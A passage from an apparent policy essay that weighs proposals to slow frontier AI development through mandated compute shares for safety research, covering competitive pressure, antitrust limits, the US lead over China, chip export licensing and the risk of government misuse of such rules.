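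In a follow-up essay, Amodei proposed five elements as a minimum for effective legislation. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. Someone who thinks alignment may remain unsolved however careful developers are will want a rule that slows capability research even at a well-run company. Minimum shares can do this where rules about good practice may not.

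The best-known number is older than all of these proposals. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is much weaker than the AI Futures Project's 25 percent, because it is a share of research rather than of all compute. At a company that uses half its chips for research, a third of research compute is about 17 percent of all compute. The AI Futures Project's minimums give customers 70 percent of all compute, which leaves 30 percent for research. Safety's 25 percent is therefore 83 percent of research compute.

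The one-third target would greatly increase safety research and hardly slow capability research, adding less than two months to the takeoff in the table above. But a budget includes salaries as well as compute, so a company could meet the target mostly by hiring people. That might suit safety teams that need reviewers more than chips, but an auditor of chip-hours couldn't confirm that the company had met the target. "Ethical use" could also cover a lot of work that has little to do with losing control of AI.

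### Whether anyone can afford to go first

Rodriguez considers the fear of losing ground to rivals the main reason that the industry can't slow itself. This fear also appears in OpenAI's safety framework, which since 2025 has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rules that bind every leading company would remove much of the fear. Audited disclosures could help even without such rules, because a company could use them to prove to its rivals that it had cut capability research.

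American antitrust law could also block a private agreement by treating a joint slowdown as competitors agreeing to restrict output or innovation, and existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection (Holland & Knight). Companies that want to coordinate would need the government's involvement, and perhaps a new exemption from Congress. So far they have only the voluntary White House Accord, which commits them to outside assessment but brings no regulation for now (NPR).

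American opponents of pacing worry that it would give China time to catch up. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. Rodriguez, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, estimates it at about six and a half months. If these estimates are right, a rule that adds ten months to the takeoff would use up the whole lead.

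But Chinese developers learn a lot from American ones. They train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American companies have shown to work, so they would have less to copy if those companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help, and concludes that limits on American inputs would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project similarly thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped entirely. A ten-month delay would use most of that year, but the government could relax the rules if China got close.

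Chip policy could change that margin. In November 2026 the US government began requiring licenses for supplying advanced chips to foreign data centers that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. The gain from the licensing rule depends on enforcement, which the article describes as uncertain.

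Some of the proposed rules would also help China directly. Published safety research is open to everyone, and so is any capability progress that comes with it. Under the age limit, an American company could sell a new model at once but would have to wait nine months before using it for AI research, while a Chinese company that bought access could use it immediately. According to ChinaTalk, delaying public releases probably preserves the American lead, because Chinese companies then have less to learn from. Combining the age limit with a delayed release would avoid giving them a head start, but the public would have to wait too.

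Governments could misuse the rules as well. Fist and colleagues want to avoid creating a regulator that might concentrate power in a few companies. The AI Futures Project considers the potential for misuse a reason to prefer compute shares to risk estimates. An official who wanted to punish a company could pressure the people assessing its risk, and nobody could prove that their judgment was biased. A minimum share would be the same for every company, and an official who took a bribe to ignore a violation would be easier to catch.

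The same minimum would burden some companies more than others, though. A company that already sells most of its compute to customers could meet a 70 percent minimum with small changes, while a new developer with few customers would have to leave most of its chips idle or find buyers quickly. Officials would also decide who may withhold code from publication and when the shares should change. A government could use those decisions to favor a company without changing the required percentages, so the auditors should publish each exception they grant and the reason for it.
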